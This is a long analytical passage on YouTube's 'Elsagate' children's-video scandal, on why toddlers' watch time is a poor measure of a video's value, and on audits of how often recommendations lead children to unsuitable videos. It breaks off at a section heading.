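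Bridle's essay had singled out the channel. YouTube closed it on or shortly before 17 November 2017, saying it had recently tightened enforcement of its child-endangerment policies (Tubefilter, 2017). Authorities in Illinois and Missouri then looked into the videos. The case was complicated because Chism lived in one state and his company was registered in the other. Police in Granite City, Illinois, told BuzzFeed News that everyone found the videos disturbing but it was hard to find a crime in them. In early December the authorities announced that Chism would not face charges, according to Tubefilter's *After Investigation, Father Behind Terminated YouTube Channel Toy Freaks Won't Face Criminal* (2017).

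Chism gave his account to the journalist Jon Ronson, who published it in *The Castle* (2026). He said that YouTube had encouraged the kind of videos and titles he used, enrolled him in an online course and given him a personal adviser. He also said that some of the most criticised clips were old family recordings, and that a notorious one, in which his younger daughter bleeds from the mouth, showed her losing a baby tooth. Chism has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, and YouTube's side of the story is missing. If he is right about the adviser, though, YouTube's staff helped shape his videos, in addition to whatever he learned from his viewing figures. He told Ronson that he regretted the channel and would give up everything he earned for it never to have happened.

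By late November the scandal had moved on to exploitative videos of real children, and several large advertisers suspended their campaigns, as Morris (2017) reported in *Major Advertisers Flee YouTube Over Videos Exploiting Children*.

### The campaign in China

Chinese authorities announced a nationwide campaign against such videos in January 2018. China News Service reported that people had copied many of the clips from YouTube to Chinese video platforms and that others were made in China. Some of the Chinese-made videos showed children being beaten with rulers or giving one another injections. One maker told The Beijing News that his daughters had appeared in a video in which they lined up to be spanked.

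China blocks YouTube, so YouTube's recommender could not have chosen these videos for Chinese children. The format had spread to platforms with their own software and payment systems. Those platforms may well have rewarded views similarly, giving Chinese creators much the same incentives, but changing YouTube's recommender could not have removed the copies on them.

### Four different kinds of video

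People used "Elsagate" for almost any video with a familiar character and an unpleasant surprise. Much of it was harmless. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes most cheap children's content on YouTube as innocuous. A video in which a copied Peppa Pig goes to the park mainly harms the character's owner. A child might have been better off watching the real programme, but such videos were no cause for alarm.

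Parodies for adults predated the scandal. Common Sense Media's *What's the deal with disturbing YouTube videos* (2020), advice from an American organisation that reviews media for families, traces the strange videos to "YouTube Poop", a genre of comic mashups of existing footage. This origin explains some of the videos, but not those with people in Spider-Man suits or those from a hundred-person cartoon studio. The makers of a foul-mouthed cartoon pony were entertaining teenagers and adults. A toddler came across it because search and recommendation software matched the character but could not distinguish the parody from the original. This is a nearly pure case of selection loss, since the video would have existed even if no child had watched it.

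Mass-produced shock videos are different, because their makers were after child viewers, or at least the traffic those viewers brought. ToyFamily copied the look of the Webs & Tiaras thumbnails, and other makers tagged upsetting stories as lessons on colours. Without the audience that YouTube had gathered around Elsa and Spider-Man, the pranksters would probably have kept making pranks. Much of the damage from these videos is adaptation loss. There is also some selection loss, because the recommender offered them even though plenty of harmless material was available.

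Videos of real children in distress need separate treatment because a measure of a video's value to viewers leaves out the children being filmed. The girls in Toy Freaks videos were screaming, but even a recommender that predicted viewer satisfaction perfectly could have promoted those videos. The Outline's *YouTube just took down the creepy kids channel Toy Freaks* noted that the channel was apparently popular with children but that parents repeatedly criticised it.

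It is often unclear which videos count as Elsagate. Webs & Tiaras, the channel most people associated with the term, showed Spider-Man injecting Elsa with brightly coloured liquid. The Awl called its stories "pretty twisted for children's content", while Tubefilter treated the channel as one of the more wholesome. It is also often impossible to tell from a single clip, such as a cartoon of a sadistic dentist, whether its creator wanted to amuse students or catch a three-year-old's attention. Anyone counting Elsagate videos has to decide such cases, and a loose definition will produce a much larger number than a strict one.

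### Bots, automation and the idea of a plot

The Kleins suspected that bots, programs that imitate viewers, had inflated the view counts. They had grounds to, since Webs & Tiaras had usually disabled the like and dislike buttons, and a video with millions of views might have a few hundred comments, mostly gibberish. The channel's makers denied using bots and said the gibberish came from small children banging on keyboards. Children rewatching the same videos on a tablet with suggestions running would also produce many views and few sensible comments. Eric argued that YouTube would have noticed cheating on such a scale, which is reasonable, though he was an interested party. When Bridle raised the possibility again in November 2017, Tubefilter noted that the essay offered no evidence for it. No published account has offered any since.

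There is slightly more evidence for the idea that software made the videos by itself. Bridle described some as randomly assembled by software, and the cheapest animations did reuse models, movements and music. But whenever reporters reached a maker, they found people. Bridle also described workers who impersonate machines, and if people under this pressure make repetitive, keyword-driven videos, then repetition is poor evidence that no person made a video. Most likely, people used templates and ordinary animation programs to work faster.

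Some members of r/ElsaGate believed that the videos were meant to groom children for abuse or to control their minds. Several pointed to a recurring sequence of colours (red, blue, yellow, pink, green) and wondered whether it was a code. Most of the forum dismissed this, and the sequence probably recurs because makers who copy a "learn colors" video also copy its colours. A member who suspected mind control admitted to The Verge that there was "No evidence to back this up". The moderators worried about a repeat of Pizzagate, a false 2016 story about a child-abuse ring in a Washington pizzeria, and banned vigilantism and accusations against named people.

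Advertising money is enough to explain why most of the known makers produced the videos. That motive does not excuse frightening children, even if the makers were not part of a conspiracy. It is unclear how badly the videos affected the children who saw them. The Verge quoted a mother who said that her autistic four-year-old was still repeating the videos' distorted screams more than two months after she had taken YouTube away. Such accounts are distressing and credible, but they come from parents who sought out a forum about the problem, so they may not be typical.

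Reporters documented that some viewers had a sexual interest in some videos of real children. Morris wrote that many of the people viewing and commenting on these videos had been described as paedophiles. Investigators did not find that those viewers had commissioned the videos or were working with the makers.

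## Why is a toddler's viewing a poor measure of a video's value?

Many of the children who watched Elsagate videos could not yet read. YouTube learned about them much as it learns about adults, from which videos they played and how long the videos ran. Children this young are a large audience. In May 2025, 62% of American parents with a child under two said the child watched YouTube, up from 45% in 2020, according to Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids*. Among parents of children aged two to four, 84% said the child watched YouTube, and 51% said the child watched it every day.

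A video can be good for a toddler because the child enjoys it, learns a word from it, or sits calmly while a parent cooks. Minutes watched reflect some of this, since a bored child may well wander off. But toddlers also keep watching for reasons that have little to do with enjoyment or learning, and they can't tell YouTube afterwards that they regret it.

### Looking without understanding

Psychologists have offered two main explanations for why children pay attention to television. One is that movement, cuts, zooms and sudden sounds keep triggering the orienting reflex, an automatic turn towards anything new. The other is that children are trying to follow what is happening. Huston and Wright proposed in 1983 that movement and other effects hold the youngest viewers' attention, and that trying to understand gradually becomes the main reason to look as children grow and get used to television.

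Pempek, Kirkorian and colleagues (2010), in *Video Comprehensibility and Attention in Very Young Children*, looked for the age at which children's attention to a video starts to depend on whether they can understand it. They showed *Teletubbies*, a programme made for toddlers, to 103 children aged 6, 12, 18 or 24 months. Each child sat on a parent's lap with toys within reach. About half the children first saw a normal ten-minute segment, and the others first saw the same segment with its shots in random order or its speech running backwards. These changes kept the pace, colours and sound effects but made the story or the words meaningless. The researchers asked parents not to steer the child's attention, and they timed every look from a recording.

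| Age | Time spent looking, normal video | Time spent looking, scrambled video | Average look, normal video | Average look, scrambled video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 58% | 56% | 9.2 seconds | 8.9 seconds |
| 12 months | 48% | 50% | 8.2 seconds | 8.0 seconds |
| 18 months | 64% | 65% | 14.6 seconds | 8.4 seconds |
| 24 months | 79% | 64% | 23.1 seconds | 9.5 seconds |

Scrambling the video made no statistically significant difference to the total time children spent looking. The two younger groups spent almost the same time looking at each version. The 24-month-olds spent more time looking at the normal one, and with 13 children in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The length of each look is more informative. From 18 months, children watched the normal video in much longer stretches and glanced often and briefly at the scrambled one. Their heart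 rates also slowed more during looks longer than 15 seconds, a sign of deeper attention.

YouTube records how long a video plays but cannot detect where a child is looking. In this experiment, both versions played for ten minutes, even for the two-year-olds who had apparently noticed that one was nonsense.

A bored toddler at home can leave. In a 1981 experiment with *Sesame Street*, children who were free to move around a room looked less at scrambled segments than at normal ones, even at 24 months. Pempek's team suspected that sitting on a lap had pushed attention close to its maximum in their own study. A two-year-old on a sofa may therefore be a better judge of a video than the table suggests, though a one-year-old strapped into a pushchair with a phone watches in conditions closer to the laboratory's.

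Effects that catch a toddler's attention can help the child follow a video. Wass and Smith (2015), in *Visual motherese?*, compare the makers of toddlers' television to a parent talking to a small child, since both have to make what the child sees and hears easy to follow. A sound can draw attention to the right object, but the same sound can accompany a toy egg or nothing in particular. Christensen (2025) lists fast pacing, bright colours and loud effects among the features that hold children's attention, and notes that children look longer at material with cuts and movement. A creator who adds these features may gain viewing time whether or not the video contains anything to understand.

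### Little of it carries over to life

Even when toddlers understand a video, they often learn less from it than from a person in the room, which psychologists call the video deficit. *Effects of screen exposure on young children's cognitive development*, a 2022 review, reports that six-month-olds copy an action about as well from a screen as from a live person, but by twelve months infants need twice as many demonstrations on screen.

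Toddlers also forget more quickly what they have seen. In *Sleep and Selective Memory Consolidation in Infants* (2025), 15-month-olds who watched actions on video showed no sign of remembering them a day later, while those who watched a live demonstration did remember. An earlier group of 15-month-olds had copied the same video actions immediately, so they had taken them in. At 24 months, children scored close to the maximum on the test.

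Strouse and Samson (2021), in *Learning from video*, combined 59 reports on children up to age six and found that they learned less from video than in person, by an average of about half a standard deviation. According to Education Week (2020), this means that if children who learn from video score at the 50th percentile, those who learn in person would score at the 69th. The gap shrinks by about half after age three. Strouse and Samson warned that weak studies and selective publication may have inflated the estimate.

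Small children can still learn from screens. EdCentral, which summarises education research, describes a meta-analysis of 63 studies of screen media and vocabulary, including e-books and apps. In the experiments, television and video had a small positive effect (0.20, compared with about 0.5 for the video deficit on the same scale). The children's average age was over three. A counting video might therefore teach a four-year-old something and a one-year-old almost nothing, even if both watch it for the same number of minutes.

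### Watching it again, and not stopping

Toddlers like videos they already know. In one home study that Pempek and colleagues cite, children aged 12 to 18 months looked at the screen 70% of the time if they had seen the video before and 59% if they had not. Repetition also helps them learn. In another experiment, doubling the number of repetitions let children in their second year copy an action from video as well as they did from a live person. A fifth viewing of the same song may therefore be good for a child, but it may also mean that a parent put on whatever worked yesterday. The replay counts the same in both cases, and a creator who sees replays add up has a reason to make more, nearly identical songs.

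Small children find it hard to stop watching videos, and the design of the player affects how hard it is. Alexis Hiniker and colleagues tested this with Coco's Videos, a tablet app that played preschoolers a planned list of YouTube videos. According to the University of Washington, where Hiniker works, the team built three versions. When the list ended, one locked the child out of further videos, another suggested a different activity, and the third kept playing new videos automatically.

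Hiniker described the results in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Research Suggests Well-Designed Preschool Apps Can Encourage Family Engagement and Self-Regulation*. When the list ended, children regularly put the tablet away and told their parents what they would do next, although they knew they could have watched more. With autoplay, they kept watching, and parents more often had to step in. The content and the children's options were the same, so the extra minutes came from autoplay. A recommender that counts those minutes would credit them to whichever videos came next.

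Toddlers probably find it even harder to stop than Hiniker's preschoolers did, because the ability to break off attention deliberately only begins to develop at around 18 months. *Early Childhood and Digital Media*, a 2024 review by Barr, Kirkorian and colleagues, describes an experiment in which toddlers protested more when they had to leave a nursery-rhyme app than when they had to leave a printed book with the same rhymes.

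### Nobody to ask

YouTube tries to correct watch time with surveys, but a two-year-old can't answer them. If YouTube predicts ratings for toddlers' viewings, it presumably bases the predictions on older people's answers. Toddlers don't write complaints either, and their parents can't comment on videos labelled "made for kids". Likes are also unreliable, because a toddler may press the button by accident.

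YouTube often does not know that the viewer is a toddler. Woods, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers*, studied 361 families with two-year-olds in an American midwestern state and found that 71.5% of the children watched YouTube or YouTube Kids. Almost half of all the children regularly watched only the main site, compared with 5.5% who regularly watched only the children's app, and many parents had not heard of the app. Most of the children whose viewing the team examined used a parent's account, so the researchers had to separate the child's videos from the parent's. YouTube's recommender receives the same mixture without that separation. Woods and colleagues think the parent's data may shape what the child is shown.

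Parents choose many of the videos at this age and could in principle supply the judgement a toddler lacks, but they often turn on a video because they need to do something else. Barr and colleagues list common reasons, such as keeping a child busy, getting a rest from childcare and managing a child's mood. Pew found that parents of under-fives were far more likely than parents of older children to say that they allowed smartphones to calm the child. For a parent who needs to cook, twenty quiet minutes are valuable, and watch time measures that value rather well. But it does not show whether the child watched *Sesame Street* or a superhero being given an injection.

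How often parents are absent is uncertain. In a 2006 survey, 68% of parents of young children said they were in the room and watching with the child all or most of the time. That was before tablets, and Barr and colleagues report that parents join in less with phones and tablets than with television. But when Woods's team asked 286 of the families where their child mostly watched, 72% said on a television, which a parent can at least hear from the next room.

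A parent's involvement can also change a video's value, so the same ten minutes of viewing can teach a toddler more in one home than in another. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment in which 15-month-olds were better at applying something they had learned on a touchscreen to a real object when a parent took part.

### What two-year-olds watch

Woods and colleagues asked families who regularly used YouTube for the last ten videos their child had watched. Between 2022 and 2024, they collected usable links from 158 families. Nine trained coders watched at least ten minutes of each video, or all of it if it was shorter. The 1,032 videos ranged from a few seconds to nearly twelve hours long, and almost three-quarters carried the "made for kids" label.

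The coders found attention-capturing effects that served no purpose in the story, such as flashing animations or stray giggling, in 39.1% of the videos. They found pleasures for the child to enjoy second-hand, such as eating sweets or a lavish birthday party, in 48.6%. Of the videos they could judge, the coders gave 16.7% a high score for educational quality, which meant teaching something in a way that suits toddlers, for example by repeating an idea in several settings or pausing for an answer. Another third had only shallow lessons, such as a character reciting colours. Serious bad behaviour, including violence, was uncommon at 5.7%.

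Newer videos tended to have more distracting effects, more brands and more second-hand pleasure. The researchers suggest that creators may be competing for attention, which fits the idea of adaptation. But the correlations are weak, and newer videos also scored slightly higher for education. The older videos in the sample may also be better than the typical video of their time, because families were still choosing them years after their release.

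The team expected children with weaker executive function (the skills people use to wait, resist an impulse or switch between rules) to watch flashier videos. They measured these skills with three tasks, including one in which the child had to leave a sweet snack under a clear cup until a bell rang. The scores were not significantly related to the content the children watched. There could still be a connection, because ten videos are a small sample of a child's viewing, parents still control much of it, and many two-year-olds could not finish the tasks. Children who completed no trials of the snack task were more likely to watch YouTube (89% against 70%), but the team looked for this pattern only afterwards.

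An earlier study of children up to age eight, Common Sense Media's *Young Kids and YouTube* (2020), had bleaker results. Its researchers collected more than 1,600 videos from 183 families in one week at the start of the pandemic. Mostafavi reported that they rated only about 4% as having high educational value and judged 27% unsuitable for the child's age. Three in ten contained at least mild physical violence, partly because the older children watched games such as *Fortnite*. The two studies covered children of different ages and defined quality differently, so the figures do not show that YouTube improved between them.

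Parents can value videos that experts rate poorly. Bonus, Dore and colleagues (2024), in *You Do You[Tube]!*, collected 973 videos from 358 parents of children aged up to eight. Their coders found that in-depth lessons were rare and potentially harmful scenes, such as physical aggression, were common. The parents, who rated the same videos, often said that the videos gave their children joy, helped them bond with others or fed an unusual interest. A child who loves lorries may get a lot out of a video with no learning goal. A low educational score therefore doesn't prove that a video's watch time overstates its value.

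None of this directly measures the gap between watch time and value. Woods and colleagues could not tell whether a child had watched a whole video or skipped it after a few seconds, so they could not check whether children watched flashier videos for longer. They also did not record what YouTube had recommended. Researchers study that separately, through audits that test the recommender from outside.

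### Older children and adults

Attention becomes a better guide to a video's value as children learn to understand what they see. At about 18 months they start to look longer at film that makes sense. In *Meaningful Memory?*, a study of cartoons, 18-month-olds remembered only those with a meaningful storyline. By the preschool years, children generally prefer material they can understand, and effects work best when they accompany it, according to *Attention to text in video predicts young children's orthographic knowledge* (2025). A five-year-old who sits through a long story has probably followed most of it, while a one-year-old may have been watching the colours.

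Adults' viewing is also an imperfect guide. Adults stay up too late watching videos they don't value, share televisions and accounts, and are affected by autoplay. *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay* raises the option of turning the feature off by default so that viewers can choose. Attentional inertia, the tendency for a look to become harder to interrupt the longer it lasts, appears in viewers from three months old to adulthood.

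Watch time is an especially poor measure for toddlers because many of the usual checks are missing at once. An adult who regrets an evening of videos can answer a survey, block a channel or decide not to come back the next day. A toddler can do little more than cry or walk away, and the youngest may not know whether the video made sense. In terms of the earlier noise model, toddlers' watch time contains more noise, and YouTube has fewer other measurements to correct it. Creators' incentives make this worse because some of the noise is predictable. A creator who knows that movement and familiar characters hold a one-year-old's attention can include them on purpose.

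### Evidence of harm

Toddlers' viewing can be a poor measure of a video's value and still favour harmless videos. The evidence that ordinary children's videos do lasting damage is weaker than public discussion often suggests. Barr and colleagues review many studies in which children who spent more time with screens had more trouble with attention, language and sleep. Most of these studies cannot establish the cause, because parents who are stressed or depressed, or whose children struggle to regulate themselves, tend to use screens more. Barr and colleagues conclude that content is a better predictor of how children fare than time alone, and that well-designed programmes such as *Sesame Street* are associated with better school readiness.

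Experiments can separate cause from effect, and several have tested children immediately after a programme. *The immediate impacts of TV programs on preschoolers' executive functions and attention*, a 2024 review, describes one in which 70 children aged two to four and a half watched a four-minute video of a narrator reading a story. The two versions differed only in the number of cuts, and children who had seen the faster one switched between toys more often afterwards. Other experiments on pace have found different results, and the review describes the overall results as inconsistent.

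*Toddlers Viewing Fantastical Cartoons* (2025) reports that toddlers had less deliberate control over their attention immediately after watching cartoons in which impossible things happen. Some AI-generated videos also show impossible things. The effect was limited as well as brief, since the toddlers were not more easily distracted by things that appeared in front of them. It is not known whether many such episodes have a cumulative effect, and finding out would take studies that follow the same children for years.

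Most of the evidence on the effects of the frightening videos at the centre of Elsagate still comes from parents' accounts, because researchers could hardly justify showing such videos to toddlers in an experiment.

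## How often do recommendations lead children to unsuitable videos?

Woods and colleagues could see which videos two-year-olds had watched, but not how the children had got to them. A parent might have searched for a video, the child might have tapped a suggestion, or autoplay might have started it. Researchers audit the recommender from outside by giving it inputs, such as a search or a click, and recording what comes back. Audits of YouTube have put the share of unsuitable material in children's recommendations at under 1% to over 40%. Most of that difference comes from what the researchers counted, which children they imitated and how they chose the next video.

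### How an audit works

An auditor starts from a search term or a video, records the recommendations, follows one of them by some rule, and repeats. Someone also has to judge whether each video suits a child. The main audit designs differ in what kind of viewer, if any, they simulate.

Some researchers study recommendations by crawling YouTube, without observing any viewers. A program collects the recommendations attached to some starting videos, then the recommendations attached to those. Researchers treat the videos and recommendations as a graph, in which each video is a point and each recommendation is an arrow to another video. Crawls can cover hundreds of thousands of videos, but they miss how YouTube adjusts recommendations to the individual viewer. Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022) systematically reviewed 23 studies of whether YouTube's recommender leads people to problematic videos,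 and only four took a viewer's history into account.

Other researchers build simulated viewers, often called sock puppets, which are browsers or accounts that follow a script. For *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, researchers programmed browsers to open the homepage, search and watch videos. The browsers recorded the suggestions on the homepage, in the search results and in the sidebar, as well as the video that autoplay loaded next. The researchers ran the browsers on machines inside the country and used each simulated viewer only once so one run could not affect another. Simulated viewers can build up a history, but most follow fixed instructions, as *AutoLike* (2025) points out, whereas a child reacts to what appears on the screen.

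Researchers can also collect the viewing histories of real people, as Woods and colleagues did. These histories show which videos a child watched but not which recommendations the child ignored. A browser plug-in can record both, but the plug-in and panel studies that Yesilada and Lewandowsky reviewed dealt with political videos, not children's.

### A crawl of 844,702 videos

Later researchers often quote a 3.5% chance that a toddler will reach an unsuitable video within ten recommendations, a figure from *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* by Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2020). They took 64 search phrases, such as "spiderman kiss elsa", from the titles of videos posted on r/ElsaGate, and 33 channels that forum members had complained about. They took another 83 phrases from a forum that lists cartoons available on YouTube, and added random and popular videos for comparison. They then followed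 the top ten recommendations from 12,097 starting videos for up to three steps, collecting 844,702 recommended videos.

Two of the researchers and one of 76 students then judged each of about 5,000 videos. They labelled a video "suitable" if it was appropriate for children aged one to five, and "disturbing" if it was aimed at those children but contained things like sexual hints, children hitting each other or frightening injections. "Restricted" videos were adult material not aimed at that age group, and "irrelevant" ones were harmless videos for older viewers. After the team dropped the 4% that all three judges labelled differently, 4,797 videos remained, of which 929 were disturbing.

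The judges' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.60, where 0 means people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. The two researchers reached 0.69 between themselves. Even with written definitions, people disagreed about many videos, as reporters had about Webs & Tiaras.

Of the labelled Elsagate-related videos, 857 of 2,380 (36%) were disturbing, compared with 47 of the 961 other children's videos (about 5%). The suitable Elsagate-related videos had substantially more views than the disturbing ones, which fits Tubefilter's impression in 2017 that the nastier skits were less popular. Titles did little to help parents avoid the disturbing videos, because both kinds named the same characters.

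Nobody could watch the whole collection, so the team trained a classifier on the labelled videos. It used the title, tags, thumbnail, viewing statistics and simple features such as length, but did not analyse the footage. It chose the right label out of four only 64% of the time. The researchers then merged the labels into two groups, unsuitable (disturbing and restricted videos) and appropriate (everything else), and accuracy rose to 84.3%. Labelling every video appropriate would have been 71.9% accurate.

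The classifier marked 2,447 of the 233,337 Elsagate-related videos in the full collection as unsuitable (about 1.1%), and 695 of the 154,957 other children's videos (about 0.5%). The rate was 0.7% in the group that began with random videos, so by this measure the other children's videos were slightly safer than a random selection.

To estimate how often a child would meet such videos, Papadamou and colleagues simulated a toddler who clicks at random. Their program searched for a phrase, opened one of the top ten results and then followed random recommendations for ten steps. It did this 100 times for each phrase. The Elsagate phrases covered subjects that had already attracted complaints. With the inappropriate words removed from these phrases, 3.5% of the walks reached at least one unsuitable video, compared with 1.3% for the other children's phrases. When the researchers grouped the phrases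 by subject, the share was 3.2% for Elsa and Spider-Man, 2.9% for Peppa Pig and 0.5% for miscellaneous cartoons.

By 10 May 2019, YouTube or the uploaders had removed 20.5% of the videos that the team had labelled disturbing. They had also removed 9.65% of the suitable videos, so some of the removals were unrelated to enforcement. Of the disturbing videos still online, 6.9% had an age restriction. The average disturbing video dated from about October 2016, a year before the scandal, so YouTube had had plenty of time to find it.

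### How classifier errors affect small percentages

The classifier was 84.3% accurate in testing, but it must have wrongly flagged far less than 15.7% of the appropriate Elsagate-related videos when it produced the 1% estimate. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged about 36,000 videos, and it flagged only 2,447 altogether. The test videos were unlike YouTube as a whole, since 28% of them were unsuitable and many came from searches that mixed disturbing videos with harmless ones about the same characters.

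A classifier can avoid false alarms by missing a lot, and the team's own checks suggest that this one did. The researchers inspected all 338 videos that the classifier had flagged during the random walks and found that 84.6% of them, about 286, were disturbing. They also inspected 300 of the 176,619 videos that it had passed as appropriate. Only 1.6% of those, about five videos, were disturbing, but the group they came from is very large:

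missed videos ≈ 1.6% × 176,619 ≈ 2,800

On this estimate, the classifier missed about ten disturbing videos for each one it caught. About 1.8% of the videos on the walks would have been disturbing, compared with the 0.2% the classifier flagged. If the missed videos were spread evenly, about 16% of ten-step walks would have reached a disturbing video.

Five videos are too few for a precise estimate, since finding five in 300 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 4%. Even the lowest of these rates would mean the classifier missed more than 900 videos, over three times as many as it caught. The judges' disagreements add to the uncertainty, because a slightly stricter person could easily find five disturbing cartoons among 300 that another person would accept. The 3.5% figure is probably too low, but the corrected figure of 16% is only a rough guess.

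### From ten clicks to a month

A risk of 3.5% sounds small, but toddlers watch a great deal. If every click carries the same risk, the risk per click is

1 − (1 − 0.035)^(1/10) ≈ 0.36%

A child who clicks 30 times a day would then have about a 10% chance of reaching at least one unsuitable video each day, and a 96% chance over 30 days. With the 1.3% figure for other children's phrases, the chances would be about 4% a day and 69% over 30 days.

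This calculation assumes that each click is independent of the last, which is probably untrue. Papadamou and colleagues found most of the unsuitable videos at the first step of their walks. A child who follows suggestions for an hour after one search may therefore run less risk per click than a child whose parent keeps starting new searches. Toddlers also rewatch videos they know, and replaying a harmless one adds no risk.

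Recommendations attached to unsuitable videos were also more likely to lead to other unsuitable videos. In the Elsagate-related part of the crawl, 3.3% of them did, about five times the 0.64% share for recommendations attached to appropriate videos. Another study in Yesilada and Lewandowsky's review similarly found that moves from safe to unsafe videos were rare but moves from one unsafe video to another were common.

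If unsuitable videos cluster around certain channels, fewer children see them, but those children see more of them, even when the average risk per click stays the same. Suppose one child in ten watches channels where 3.6% of clicks lead to an unsuitable video, and the other nine never encounter one. The average risk is still 0.36% per click, but after a month only about 10% of the children have seen an unsuitable video, and each of them has seen about 32.

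### Frightening thumbnails for older children

Radesky and colleagues got much higher figures when they imitated children aged six to eleven. In January 2022 a researcher used a new laptop and Wi-Fi router, without logging in to YouTube, so that earlier browsing could not affect the results. The researcher searched for 12 popular terms, including "Minecraft", "MrBeast" and "try not to laugh", and played the first result that was not an advertisement. When a video ended, the researcher took a screenshot of the 12 recommended thumbnails and clicked one chosen by random number. Twenty screenshots for each term produced 2,880 thumbnails.

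Coders found something creepy, bizarre or disturbing in 44.6% of the thumbnails, and violence, danger or pranks in 40.6%. Most of these cases were slight or only implied. The disturbing element was clear in 15.3% of the thumbnails and the violence in 9.7%. The figures varied by search term, and 79.2% of the thumbnails reached from "Flamingo", a gaming channel, had something creepy in them.

These results are compatible with Papadamou's 1%. The coding scheme counted skeletons, monsters and lava, which are common in *Minecraft*, and the coders judged only the thumbnails, so a frightening image may have led to a mild video. The children were also supposed to be older, and they were searching for gaming and comedy, which YouTube mostly treats as material for a general audience. Radesky and colleagues suggest that the lower figure for toddlers may mean that platforms have managed to label and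 filter videos clearly meant for the youngest viewers.

Radesky and colleagues had expected disturbing thumbnails to become more common as the researcher moved further from the original search, but neither disturbing nor violent thumbnails showed a significant trend over the 20 steps. The only features that changed were visual loudness (bright colours, capital letters and crowded images), which rose slightly, and gender stereotypes, which fell. They think the thumbnails may have been so extreme from the start that random clicking could make little difference.

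A simple model shows why. Let *a* be the share of disturbing recommendations beside a harmless video, and *b* the share beside a disturbing one. If the viewer clicks at random and *s* is the share at one step, then

next *s* = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × *s*

When *a* and *b* are close together, *s* settles almost immediately. For unsuitable videos, Papadamou's crawl gives *a* = 0.64% and *b* = 3.3%. If a third of the search results were unsuitable, the model would predict 1.5% at the next step and about 0.7% after that, which may be why the random walks reached most of their unsuitable videos early. For Radesky's older children, the share of creepy thumbnails settled at around 45%, though it may have started there. If nearly half of the videos YouTube can offer a *Minecraft* fan have creepy thumbnails, the share will be about the same on the first screen as on the twentieth.

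One would expect that pattern if creators had already adapted. Once most of them have copied the alarming style, viewers see it everywhere, without having to follow a trail of recommendations. But other explanations also fit the flat trend. A recommender that preferred creepy thumbnails equally at every step would produce the same trend even if the available videos were much milder overall. Radesky and colleagues also point out that random clicks may have kept the recommender from moving towards more extreme material, because the clicks showed no consistent preference.

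### When the viewer has a taste

The Tech Transparency Project's *YouTube Leads Young Gamers to Videos of Guns, School Shootings* (2023) describes a test using accounts with a history of watching gaming videos. The project, an American watchdog group, set up two accounts for nine-year-old boys and two for 14-year-olds. Each account watched at least 100 gaming videos in full three times and liked every one. One account in each pair then watched 50 of the videos that YouTube recommended, and the other watched none. For 30 days in November 2022, the researchers logged every recommendation on the four homepages.

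| Account | Recommendations of real-firearms videos in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Age 9, watched recommendations | 382 |
| Age 9, watched none | 34 |
| Age 14, watched recommendations | 1,325 |
| Age 14, watched none | 172 |

Some of the videos showed what powerful guns do to a model of a human head. The account that watched recommendations received roughly eleven times as many gun videos as the other account in its pair at age nine, and roughly eight times as many at 14.

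The study used only one account of each kind, so chance could explain part of the difference, and the totals include repeat recommendations of the same video. The researchers also don't explain how they chose the 50 videos. If they picked ones about guns, YouTube was recommending more of what the accounts had watched, as recommenders are designed to do. A real nine-year-old might have chosen differently. However, YouTube still recommended gun videos to the accounts that watched only gaming videos and none of its recommendations.

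YouTube also recommended *My Friend Dahmer*, a film about a serial killer, to both nine-year-olds' accounts. The film was on YouTube's own film channel, which had wrongly rated it PG instead of R. A mistaken label can therefore lead to a child being shown an unsuitable video even when no creator is trying to reach children.

The wider research is similarly divided. Of the 23 studies that Yesilada and Lewandowsky reviewed, 14 implicated the recommender in leading people to problematic videos, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate it. Four of the studies concerned material unsafe for children. All four found that children could reach it, but their findings differed on how likely this was. One team, Stöcker and Preuss, described the unsuitable recommendations as collateral damage from a system built for other purposes, and blamed autoplay in particular.

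### Audits of Shorts

Recent audits have focused on Shorts, where viewers swipe from one clip to the next instead of choosing from a grid. YouTube's public data service does not cover Shorts, so researchers have to use the site itself. For *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025), which was not about children, researchers opened each starting clip in a fresh, logged-out browser and scrolled ten clips deep.

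*Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues, 2026) compared accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 18-year-olds on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. When the YouTube accounts only scrolled, the researchers judged 15% of the clips shown to the 13-year-old accounts harmful, compared with 8.17% for the 18-year-old accounts. The first harmful clip appeared on the younger accounts after about three minutes on average.

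Most of the clips were less serious than one might assume from the percentage alone. In an earlier version of the paper, Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025) graded the clips by severity. Of the clips shown to the 13-year-olds' accounts that only scrolled, none was rated high and about 0.5% were rated medium. The low grade included comedy about sensitive subjects. When the accounts also searched for terms such as "football", the difference between the ages almost disappeared, with 8% for the 13-year-olds and 8.33% for the 18-year-olds. A real effect of age would probably have been more consistent, and the researchers call their study small.

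Their checking procedure also had a gap like the one in Papadamou's classifier. One person judged each clip, and a second reviewed only the clips the first had called harmful, so the second could correct false alarms but not misses. The researchers also gave the 13-year-olds' accounts the loosest parental settings available, so the results provide little evidence about children whose parents choose stricter ones.

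This research covers younger children less often. Xue, Nishimine and colleagues (2025), in *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms*, analysed 4,492 short videos that YouTube, TikTok and Instagram recommended in spring 2023 to 396 invented profiles of eight-year-olds and 16-year-olds. Human coders marked whether each video was clearly meant for children, problematic for under-13s or mentally distressing. On average, 16% of a video's coders called it problematic and 17% called it distressing, while only 4% thought it was meant for children. The figures combine all three platforms and both ages, so they do not give a rate for an eight-year-old on YouTube. They do suggest that these profiles were shown general material, some of it unsuitable, instead of children's videos. The unsafe clips also drew less engagement than the others, so the recommenders were not simply showing these profiles the most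 popular videos.

*How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (The New York Times, 2026) tested recommendations from a starting point closer to a toddler's. Its reporters watched videos from channels such as CoComelon in a private browser at different times of day, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. In one session, more than 40% of the clips appeared to contain AI-generated images. This figure is not comparable with Papadamou's because AI-generated clips are not necessarily disturbing.

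### What audits miss

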